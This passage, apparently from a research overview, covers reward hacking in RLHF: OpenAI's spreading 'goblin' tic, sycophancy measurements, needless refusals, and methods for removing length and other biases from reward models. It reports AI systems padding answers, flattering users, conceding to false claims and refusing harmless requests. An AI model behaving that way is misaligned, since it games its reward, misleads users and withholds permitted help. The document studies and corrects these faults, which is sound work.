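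This comparison is less controlled than a test on matched pairs. Outputs that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have been responding to the playfulness. The reward could still explain the habit in that case, because training also reinforces whatever often accompanies high-scoring answers. But the difference matters for the repair, because a developer who only penalised the word would leave a reward that still favoured whatever else those answers had in common. OpenAI also reports only how many datasets showed the advantage, not how large it was.

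### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared outside it. To see whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked how often the model used creature words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the prompt started lower.

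The Nerdy personality was a system prompt given to the same network that answers everyone else, so what the network learned with that prompt could affect its other answers. A training step that makes a word likelier after one prompt will often make it somewhat likelier after others unless another part of training counteracts this, and no reward had been designed to favor answers without goblins.

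The tic also spread by a second route, through the training data. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns by imitation. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style and some of the favoured outputs contain the tic. As training continues, the tic appears in more outputs. Some of these become fine-tuning examples, and a model that imitates them produces the tic more readily, with or without the original reward.

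A KL penalty would not break this loop and could even help preserve the habit. If $\beta = 0.1$ and a goblin earns an extra 0.1 points of reward, the exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of an answer with a goblin, relative to an otherwise equal answer without one, by $e^{0.1/0.1}$, or about 2.7. If the next starting model imitates those outputs perfectly, the penalty measures distance from a model that already produces goblins at the higher rate, so keeping them incurs no penalty. Removing the bonus at this point would leave the odds at 2.7 times their original level, while another round with the bonus would raise them to 7.4 times the original level. Real pipelines mix in other data, and OpenAI hasn't published the objective it used, so the size of the effect is only illustrative.

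GPT-5.5 seems to have inherited the habit in something like this way. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins and gremlins became rarer in GPT-5.4's traffic. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality at all, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in them. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons that had become tics. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

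GPT-5.5's training had also started before OpenAI found the cause, so the model may have learned the habit partly from old outputs and partly from the faulty reward. OpenAI does not say how much each contributed.

### How far each remedy reached

After diagnosing the problem, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered training data that contained creature words. It also added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, where employees had immediately noticed GPT-5.5's tendency to mention goblins. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and all other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

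| Remedy | What it fixed | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Changing ChatGPT's system prompt | Much of the flattery, quickly | The flattering policy and its reward |
| Rolling GPT-4o back | The flattery that the April update had added | The mixture of rewards, until OpenAI changed it |
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | The largest source of goblins in ChatGPT | The habit in other answers and in stored outputs |
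| Removing the Nerdy reward signal | Further reinforcement in later training | What existing models and datasets had already picked up |
| Filtering the training data | Imitation of old outputs with known creature words | Tics not yet on the list, and models already trained |
| Instructing Codex | Most stray creatures in Codex, if the model obeys | The habit itself |

OpenAI demonstrated the last point by publishing a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for anyone who wants the creatures back.

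Of these remedies, only removing the reward signal is plainly a repair in the strict sense. Filtering the data belongs with it, because the next model would otherwise still learn the goblin habit by imitation. If the old reward stayed in place, reinforcement learning could bring the habit back even with clean data.

The frog example suggests that the filter needs some judgement, because an overly strict one would remove sensible answers about wildlife or fantasy novels. The filter also depends on someone having noticed the tic. A habit of starting answers with mild praise could pass through the same loop, and it would be much harder to notice than mentions of goblins.

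OpenAI's account, published on 29 April 2026, convincingly explains where the goblins came from. It doesn't establish that they have gone, because it gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the two changes. The company was still working on its models' verbal habits that September. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that the side-by-side examples OpenAI released to show less stock terminology and awkward phrasing in newer models were selected demonstrations, not measured rates.

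### Whether the flattery stayed away

Outside researchers can test for flattery more easily than they can count mentions of goblins in private traffic. The clearest sign of improvement is a drop in open praise. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) held long simulated conversations with GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5, both in ChatGPT and through the API, the interface that lets software call a model directly. A language model checked each reply for overt praise or sycophancy and rated the intensity of any it found from 1 to 3. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reports that the average in ChatGPT was 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5, while through the API it was 1.98 and 0.77.

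That is a drop of more than half, and it followed changes to GPT-5 that OpenAI said were designed to reduce sycophancy. The faulty April version was in use for only a few days, so the comparison is presumably with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI considered acceptable. If so, the later training reduced sycophancy further than the rollback had.

Less obvious forms of sycophancy have been harder to remove. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, point out that GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark built largely on requests for personal advice. Many of these come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The benchmark checks whether replies validate the writer's feelings, soften criticism, or accept the writer's framing of events when other readers had found the writer at fault.

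Some of this may be ordinary kindness. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a different test, objects that ELEPHANT's validation score responds to any acknowledgement of feelings, even at the start of a correct and independent answer. Another part of ELEPHANT is harder to explain as kindness. It presents the same conflict from each side and counts the cases in which a model tells both people that they did nothing wrong, even though the two verdicts can't both be right.

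Klem and Peters collected 57,000 responses from ChatGPT-5.3 and three rival chatbots, and found that the versions ordinary people use were generally more sycophantic than the same models accessed through the API. The difference varied a good deal between models, and on one measure it was strongly reversed for DeepSeek. Almost all published tests use the API, so they may underestimate the sycophancy the public sees. A model could also pass a developer's sycophancy test before launch and then behave worse in the product.

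Giving way under pressure is a different weakness again. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user who is mistaken and won't let the matter drop. They counted how often the model under test ended up asserting the user's false claim as its own view. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did so on 25% of questions with a false premise within five turns, and on 65% within 25. On questions that rested on a stereotype, the figures were 0% and 20%. (The first pair includes 2% of questions on which the model never gave the right answer.)

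GPT-5.6 Terra was nevertheless the most resistant of the four commercial models in the test. The rise from 25% to 65% means that a short test could make a model look much firmer than it is, although few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns. SPINE doesn't measure praise, so its results don't rule out a lasting reduction in the kind of flattery seen in April 2025.

These results suggest that OpenAI reduced open flattery and that the reduction lasted at least into GPT-5. They don't show that it cured sycophancy in general. They also don't show which change was responsible, since GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in far more than its feedback signals. The reward may also not be the only cause of sycophancy. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) traced several families of models through their training and found that in most of them sycophancy was present before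 post-training, the stage that includes RLHF. Later stages could increase or reduce it. A model could therefore still flatter users after its developer removed every signal that favours flattery.

There is little evidence about the newest models. Wu and colleagues reviewed the eight main developers' current models up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and saw no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. Their result is mildly reassuring about the industry but is weak evidence about any one company's repair.

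Meanwhile, some users wanted the old behaviour back. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) recounts that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after users objected. Kirgis and colleagues note complaints that GPT-5 had lost the rapport people had built with its predecessor. In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised a version with a personality closer to what people had liked in GPT-4o, which would act like a friend only if the user wanted it to. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

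## How can a known bias be removed from a reward model?

OpenAI could delete the reward signal behind the goblins because it had only encouraged a personality that ChatGPT no longer offered. A developer whose main reward model is biased toward long answers can't simply delete the model, because it also provides most of the training signal about what makes an answer good. The developer has to remove the length bias without losing the rest of that signal.

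Researchers have been trying to remove length bias for longer than any other. According to *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), Singhal and colleagues showed in 2023 that a reward based only on length could reproduce most of RLHF's improvement. Singhal's group then tried stronger KL penalties, length cut-offs and better-balanced preference data. According to *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), answers still grew longer, and the changes to the reward model either lowered its accuracy or left much of its correlation with length. Another method from 2023 trained a small reward model to learn the biases and a larger one to learn the true reward. Padding still occurs, and in their survey Wang and colleagues group it with the surface-level exploits that they call the most common form of reward hacking.

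### A worked example

Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's quality plus 0.01 points per word, and three answers compete.

| Answer | Quality | Words | Raw score | After subtracting 0.01 per word | After subtracting 0.015 per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 100 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 300 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| C | 1.8 | 20 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

B has the lowest quality but the highest raw score. Subtracting 0.01 per word ranks the answers correctly, with A first, C second and B last. Subtracting 0.015 per word puts the 20-word answer C above A. Any deduction between about 0.009 and 0.0125 per word gives the right order, so the developer has a little room for error.

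The developer can't see the 0.01. What they can do is collect many scored answers and fit a line through score against length. The slope of that line is

$$\text{slope} = 0.01 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{quality}, \text{length})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{length})}$$

If longer answers in the data are also better, by 0.005 points per word, the slope is 0.015. Subtracting that slope removes the real advantage along with the bias. This mistake is easy to make because fuller explanations usually take more words. The resulting reward models would be much like the newer ones that Fein and colleagues tested, which penalize correct answers for being wordy.

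### Subtracting an estimate

The crudest correction is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each word or character. Huang and colleagues used 0.001 points per character for every reward model in their comparisons. But reward models use different scales, so the same penalty may barely affect one model's scores and overwhelm another's.

One method estimates from data how length affects a reward model's scores. It assumes that each score is the true reward plus a bias that depends only on length. For each answer, it fits a line through the scores of answers of similar length, giving the most weight to those closest in length, and subtracts the score that the line predicts. The estimated effect therefore doesn't have to follow a single straight line and can, for example, level off for very long answers. The method requires no retraining, and correcting 300,000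 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

Across 33 reward models, this raised the average score on the RewardBench benchmark by 3.11 points, and the models with the strongest bias gained most. However, the method assumes that longer and shorter answers are equally good on average, which is false when longer answers really are better. Huang and colleagues also fitted their curve to the same RewardBench answers they tested it on. They didn't use the labels, but the correction might work less well on new kinds of answers.

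Later papers refine the estimate of how length affects reward. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a small model to learn this relationship, because many earlier methods had assumed it was linear. *CoLD* (2025), a paper on length bias in models that grade mathematical reasoning, separates length from quality and recombines them differently for each question, which at least allows for questions that deserve long answers.

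Another weakness of a single curve for all questions is that it mixes differences between questions with differences between answers to the same question. For example, questions that call for an essay attract longer answers than questions that call for a date. Reinforcement learning depends mainly on differences between answers to the same question, because the policy has to choose among possible answers to a given prompt.

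### Separate outputs for quality and length

Chen and colleagues deal with length while the reward model is still in training. Their model has two outputs on top of one shared network, a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$. The sum of the two has to predict the labellers' choices through the usual Bradley-Terry loss. An additional term divides the work between them:

$$|\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

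Here $L$ is the answer's length and $\rho$ is the correlation over a batch of answers. Training makes this term as small as possible, which pushes the quality score towards no correlation with length and the length score towards a perfect one. A third term keeps the weights of the two outputs at right angles, so that they draw on different features of the network. The developer then discards the length output and trains the policy on $r_Q$ alone. (Hence the name ODIN, after the god who gave up an eye for wisdom.)

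The team trained the model on about 22,000 human comparisons. One measure of rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. The small drop in accuracy may reflect the removal of the bias rather than a worse model. Labellers had chosen the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so a model that no longer favours length should agree with them slightly less often.

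Where labellers preferred the longer answer, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4%. Where they preferred the shorter one, it rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, still worse than chance. Choices in favour of shorter answers may be harder to predict, or some preference for length may survive within each prompt. The correlation term is computed on batches of mixed prompts, so it can miss such a preference, as a single curve can.

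Policies trained on the quality score were nevertheless better than policies trained with a length penalty. Eight student raters preferred their answers at all three lengths compared, and scores on general benchmarks barely changed. Raising the KL penalty also kept answers short, but it lowered their quality.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) also changes how the reward model is trained, adding a "causal regularisation" term to discourage spurious correlations. It reports better results with this term than with a length penalty. When the researchers made the term stronger, the reward model ranked shorter answers higher among 50 candidates, so the developer still has to choose the term's strength.

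### Training on matched pairs

The matched pairs that reveal a bias can also serve as training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to increase one feature while changing as little else as possible. They then took pairs in which the altered answer was labeled as worse, added them to existing preference data, and fine-tuned reward models on the combined data.

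After the correction, the models disagreed with the majority of human raters on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often models and people preferred the altered answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, with no substantial loss of performance on RewardBench. The models' overall preferences therefore moved much closer to people's, but they still often disagreed about particular answers.

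Labelling the altered answer as worse can also push the model too far. Let $\Delta$ be the plain answer's score minus the padded answer's. The loss $-\ln\sigma(\Delta)$ is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the plain answer leads by one point and 0.05 when it leads by three. However large the gap, widening it always lowers the loss a little more. If the developer labels the pair as a tie instead, the loss is

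$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln\sigma(\Delta) + \ln\sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

When two answers are labeled a tie, the reward model's training loss is lowest, at 0.69, if it scores them equally, and rises to 0.81 if either answer leads by a point. A tie is the right label when the answers differ only in a feature that shouldn't matter. If the feature does harm, the answer that has it should be labeled worse.

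Human raters mostly agreed with reward models about list formatting, so the models' preference for the version with a list, 89.5% of the time, is less of a bias than it looks. Disagreement was about 15%, the lowest for any feature. Training on pairs that label every list as worse would remove a preference that people share.

### Removing a direction from the representation

Fein and colleagues correct finished reward models without retraining them. In a typical reward model, the last layer takes a long list of numbers that represents the answer, $h$, and multiplies it by a list of weights, $w$, to produce the score. The researchers averaged $h$ over wordy correct answers, averaged it again over concise correct answers to the same questions, and took the difference. Rescaled to length one, this difference is a direction $p$ that represents wordiness. They then removed it from the representation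 of every answer:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Because the last layer is linear, the effect on the score is easy to work out:

$$r' = r - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$$

The quantity $p \cdot h$ measures how wordy the answer is according to the model's representation, and $w \cdot p$ is the weight of wordiness in the score. This method also subtracts an estimate of the bias, but the estimate is better. Both groups of answers are correct, so a general tendency for longer answers to be right can't inflate it. If the reward model penalises wordiness, $w \cdot p$ is negative and the same operation adds points back to wordy answers.

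That is roughly what happened on RewardBench 2. In the old DeBERTa model, which favours long answers, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In Skywork-Llama-8B, which had penalised wordy answers too heavily, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31.

Average accuracy on the benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and it was the same when the researchers removed directions for length, position and hedging together. They describe the corrected models as statistically no worse than the originals, but their test allowed a margin of five points. The top five models on the leaderboard span about five points, so a correction could noticeably reduce accuracy and still pass the test.

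In a test closer to real use, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to the same question. On mathematics, the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% before the correction to 62.8% after it, and the correlation between reward and length within each question fell from 0.076 to 0.007. On general prompts, that correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04, a better result than Huang and colleagues' calibration achieved. For these prompts, the researchers computed a new direction instead of reusing the one from mathematics, because the choice of examples matters for open-ended questions.

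The method can also remove useful information. In another experiment, Fein and colleagues attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the reward model preferred high confidence when it had picked the right answer. They then removed the directions associated with the three statements. The correlation between preferred confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing the directions at half strength kept Skywork-Llama-8B at 0.35, while removing them at one and a half times full strength left both models near zero. A developer would therefore have to tune the strength separately for each reward model, using a test that can detect this kind of damage.

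### Ensembles and adversarial training

A developer can also train several reward models and combine their scores. The simplest method is to take the average. A more conservative method subtracts the standard deviation from the average, so an answer scores lower when the models disagree about it. Both methods help with errors that differ from model to model, but models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share a preference for longer answers, and combining their scores doesn't remove a shared bias.

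In the worked example, suppose three reward models add 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 points per word. Averaging their scores gives the original biased score, so B still wins. Subtracting the standard deviation lowers B's score by 0.6 points and A's by 0.2, which leaves B ahead 3.9 to 2.8. The developer would have to subtract nearly four standard deviations to put A first.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* that earlier studies found ensembles slow reward hacking without preventing it. Their own measurements suggest one reason, which is that penalising disagreement between reward models mostly adds noise when the answers are ordinary. In a simulation with a gold reward model, the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and answer quality was −0.05 for ordinary answers, compared with −0.70 for answers written to fool one of the two models.

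Disagreement between reward models is therefore more useful for finding bad answers than for adjusting every score. Bukharin and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train an attacker policy to write answers that one reward model scores above average and another scores very low. They keep the clearest cases and pair each with an ordinary answer labelled as better. They then add about 1,000 of these pairs to the preference data and retrain the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

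The attacker found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human raters judged the answers worse in 79% to 100% of cases.

Policies trained on the hardened reward models stayed better than their starting model for two to three times as many steps as usual, and in the simulation their responses grew much less in length than usual. Their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit is more room for error for developers who can't tell exactly when to stop training. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, improving by almost three points on difficult chat questions and falling by about one on easy ones. The process takes three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF. Adding more attack examples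 made the policies worse, which the researchers attributed to the examples' lack of variety.

### Correcting a policy that already has the habit

Beigi and colleagues start later, with a policy that has already learned an exploit. They split the reward that their detector, IR3, has reconstructed into a part due to the features it flagged, $R_{\mathrm{hack}}$, and the remainder, $R_{\mathrm{clean}}$. They tried four ways of using this split:

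- Method A continues reinforcement learning on $R_{\mathrm{clean}}$ alone.
- Method B uses $R_{\mathrm{clean}} - \eta R_{\mathrm{hack}}$, so flagged features now lose points.
- Method C maximises $R_{\mathrm{clean}}$ while holding the average of $R_{\mathrm{hack}}$ under a ceiling, typically 10% to 20% of its original level. The penalty grows while the policy is above the ceiling and shrinks when it is below.
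- Method D avoids reinforcement learning. It samples several answers to each prompt, keeps the one that scores best under method B's reward if its $R_{\mathrm{hack}}$ is low enough, and trains the policy to imitate it.

The tests again covered the synthetic exploit, padding and needless refusals.

| Training | True reward (simulation) | Answers both longer and worse | Wins at equal length | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
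|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 3.52 | 42% | 50.0% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 3.78 | 35% | 54.8% | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 32% | 56.2% | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| Method A | 4.21 | 21% | 63.5% | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Method B | 4.38 | 16% | 67.2% | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Method C | 4.35 | 15% | 68.5% | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Method D | 4.12 | 24% | 71.8% | 11.5% | 90.2% |

All four methods beat the general-purpose remedies, and the policies stayed within 3% of their original performance on tests of general ability. Method D takes about half the resources of the others and, by the researchers' estimate, brings about 80% of the gains. Its 71.8% win rate may be a misprint, because the researchers rank D last overall and highlight C's 68.5% as the best win rate.

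Method B did better than A on every measure, which is surprising at first. With $\eta = 0.5$, it would turn the worked example's bonus of 0.01 per word into a penalty of 0.005 per word, the same overcorrection that put C above A.

The KL penalty may explain this. In method A, it keeps the policy close to a version that already pads its answers, so the habit can outlast the reward for it, as it could with the goblins. Beigi and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, a policy with a bad habit may need to be trained against it. That training should end when the habit does, or the policy will start to drop words that readers need. Method C comes closest to this, because its penalty decreases by itself.

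None of the four methods changes the original reward model, so the next policy trained on it would probably pad its answers again.

### Does the bias need a name?

A developer must identify a bias, such as length, before subtracting its effect, building matched pairs or adding a separate output for it. If every correction required this, policies would go on exploiting the biases that developers had not identified.

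In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to remove biases without having to name them. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to list the qualities that make an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of these qualities, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

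This alone would not make the reward model ignore anything, so Crome adds a second kind of pair. It takes two existing answers, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If the question is about boiling an egg and both answers are about tax, neither answer is useful, so any difference in their scores must come from something like length or style, and nobody has to specify which.

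Crome raised the RewardBench accuracy of a nine-billion-parameter model trained by the Bradley-Terry method from 79.1% to 85.5%. Most of the gain came from safety questions, and accuracy on easy chat questions fell by a point. On difficult chat questions, Crome was three points behind an earlier method that pairs prompts with random answers from elsewhere. The researchers also tested 23 changes that shouldn't affect an answer's rank, such as paraphrases and irrelevant comments. In the best set-up, Crome did better on 21 of them, though it hadn't trained on any.

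So a reward model can become less sensitive to features that nobody has listed, but the tie pairs may not have this effect for every such feature. A network could learn to give equal scores to irrelevant answers and still favour length among relevant ones. The results on altered answers suggest that some of the insensitivity carries over, but they can't show whether it extends to a bias that nobody has thought to test.

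Crome also depends on what the language model treats as a mark of a good answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that leading language models used as judges preferred sycophantic versions of answers about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred them only about half the time. If such a model treated agreement with the user as a mark of a good answer, Crome would train the reward model to favor it.

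The attacker that Bukharin and colleagues train needs no list of biases either, and a developer would be unlikely to guess that missing punctuation would raise a score. It does need a second reward model that rates the answer correctly, and Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss an error that all the reward models share. IR3 relies on people to supply examples of the exploit. The objection therefore holds only in part. These methods can work without anyone naming the bias, but each needs a source of judgement that doesn't share it.

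Identifying a bias isn't always enough to remove it. Fein and colleagues could measure sycophancy and find a direction for agreement with the user, but when they removed the direction, they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other harm. Unlike padding, which is usually a fault whatever the question, agreement is a fault only when the user is mistaken. The reward models had the knowledge to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, since they had got these questions right without a suggestion, but removing a single direction doesn't make the score depend on that knowledge.

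## Can the correction be learned from human comparisons?

Some rewards are formulas that people write, like the points in CoastRunners or the rules that Mu and colleagues added to a helpfulness score. Designers usually repair these formulas by hand. They train a policy, watch what it does, edit the formula and train again.

### Train, watch, edit, repeat

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 24 practitioners about the last reward function they had designed. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error, and seven had edited it to remove a loophole they had seen the agent exploit.

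To see how well people do this, the researchers gave 30 participants with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent has 200 steps to eat as often as it can. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. Participants set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

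Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but their best policy failed when the two were in opposite corners. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for neither. This ranks the situations fairly sensibly, but rewards add up over 200 steps. The best policy is therefore to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, which collects 0.3 on most steps and avoids the risk of a long thirsty walk back from the food.

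Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants scored how good each state was in isolation, and only 30% mentioned that the agent would accumulate rewards. The points in CoastRunners have the same fault, because they reward every target hit even though it is bad for the agent to keep hitting targets forever.

Trial and error also tends to fit the reward to the training set-up. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded an earlier reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents ate when trained on them. They ranked them once with a discount factor of 0.99 and again with 0.8. The discount factor sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.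 The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07. A hand-made repair that looks sound may therefore fail when the developer changes the learning algorithm or its settings.

These results come from one toy problem and a single hour of work. Professionals with weeks to spend would presumably do better, though the problem had only four numbers to set.

### The written reward as evidence

Designers make mistakes, so perhaps an agent shouldn't take their reward formulas literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a written reward as evidence about what its designer wanted. Designers choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the environments they have in mind, so it gives little evidence about anything those environments lacked.

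The formal version describes behaviour by a list of features, such as the number of steps on grass, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. If the designer really wants the weights $w^*$, the probability that she writes down the weights $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(c\; w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\right)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature list of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in the training environment, and $c$ measures how good the designer is at specifying rewards. Bayes' rule then inverts the formula to give each candidate for $w^*$ a probability.

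In the paper's main example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. She has not thought of lava, and her training maps contain none. One candidate for the reward she intended ignores lava, and another, otherwise identical, deducts 10 points for crossing it. On maps without lava, both give every possible behaviour the same score, so she was equally likely to write her formula under either, and seeing it doesn't change their relative odds. A short cut across lava that saves two points' worth of time is worth +2 under the first candidate and −8 under the second, so a robot that plans for the worst plausible candidate goes round the lava.

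In simulations, robots that planned this way entered lava much less often than robots that optimized the formula as written. The method also helped in a model of reward hacking, where two sensors gave matching readings on all the training terrain but different readings on lava. It did less well when the formula relied on a classifier that assigned every square, including lava, to one of the familiar terrain types.

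The caution also makes the robot avoid pleasant surprises, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the uncertainty to be better used for asking the designer follow-up questions, and *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a procedure that asks about the states where the inferred reward is least certain. The inference still needs a prior over possible true rewards and, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, a feasible way to update it. These requirements are hard to meet when the reward is a large neural network.

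A more basic obstacle to repairing exploits is that inverse reward design assumes the written reward works well in the environment it was written for. The boat in CoastRunners circled on the same course where OpenAI trained it. Under the formula above, the circling would be evidence that the designers wanted circling. RLHF policies also find many of their exploits during training, so the developer needs information that the written reward doesn't contain.

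### Adding a correction

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, get that information by asking people to compare behaviour. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the written reward $r_0$ and adds a correction $g$, which is a neural network:

$$r = r_0 + g$$

Both parts score single steps, and the score of a whole run, or trajectory, is the sum over its steps, with later steps counting slightly less. The correction starts at zero, and each round then has four stages:

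1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record several runs of this policy and several of a reference policy, which might come from simple rules or an older system.
3. Pair every run of one with every run of the other, and ask which run in each pair is better.
4. Fit $g$ afresh to all the comparisons collected so far, and start the next round.

PBRR uses the reference policy only for comparison, so the new policy can move as far from it as the corrected reward leads. A KL penalty would instead keep the new policy close to the reference policy.

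The loss for fitting $g$ has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}(r_0+g) + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\left[g(\tau_w)^2 + g(\tau_l)^2\right] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_w)^2$$

In each pair, $\tau_w$ is the run the labeller preferred and $\tau_l$ is the other. $D^+$ contains the pairs that the written reward ranks as the labeller did, and $D^-$ contains the pairs it ranks the opposite way.

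The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the total scores of the two runs. The second pulls the correction towards zero on both runs wherever the written reward ranked the runs correctly. The third pulls the correction towards zero on only the preferred run wherever the written reward ranked them incorrectly. Lowering the rejected run's score therefore fixes a wrong ranking with the smallest penalty.

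Suppose the written reward in the boat race gives circling 10 points and finishing 5. The Bradley-Terry model then gives finishing a chance of $\sigma(5-10)$, or 0.7%, of winning the comparison. If the labeller picks finishing, the first term of the loss is 5.0. A correction of −8 on circling reduces its score to 2, which raises finishing's chance to $\sigma(3)$, or 95%, and cuts that term to 0.05.

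Adding 8 points to finishing would also give 95%, so the comparison alone doesn't determine which correction to use. The third term favors lowering the rejected run's reward, which adds no penalty, over raising the preferred run's reward by 8, which adds a penalty of $64\lambda_2$.

The choice affects what the policy does next. For example, the reference policy might finish the course slowly and score 5 points, while a fast finish that nobody has compared yet would score 7.

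| Behaviour | Written reward | After lowering circling by 8 | After raising the slow finish by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Fast finish | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Slow finish (reference) | 5 | 5 | 13 |

If the correction lowers the reward for circling, the fast finish has the highest reward. If it raises the reward for the slow finish instead, the next policy will imitate the reference policy, and later rounds are less likely to find anything better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that in a one-step problem of this kind with $n$ possible actions, one well-chosen comparison is enough, while random selection takes an average of $n/2$ comparisons to include the exploit.

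Lowering scores makes most sense if written rewards are over-optimistic, meaning they overrate bad behaviour more than they underrate good behaviour. The researchers argue that most published examples of reward hacking fit this description. They also shrink $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ as the number of pairs on which the written reward and the labels agree grows, so that enough comparisons can override the assumption of over-optimism.

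The second term can also stop the repair too early. If the best route scored only 3 under the written reward, PBRR might never try it. The policy would learn the fast finish, and labellers would prefer that to the slow one. The written reward would already rank the two the same way, so the correction would not change. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a small example in which PBRR gets stuck this way on behaviour that beats the reference policy but isn't the best available.

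### Results on four control tasks

The experiments use four simulated tasks from earlier research on reward hacking. In each, a policy that maximises the written reward scores poorly on the true reward, which the experimenters know.

| Task | What the written reward encourages | Source of the reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Strict lockdowns even when few people are infected | Imitation of real government strategies | 6,241 |
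| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Saving money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitation of a few runs by a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Steering autonomous cars on a highway | Blocking the on-ramp, which keeps average speed high | Imitation of a few runs by a model of human driving | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Standing at a sprinkler that makes all tomatoes look watered | Training on a grid with fewer tomatoes | 361 |

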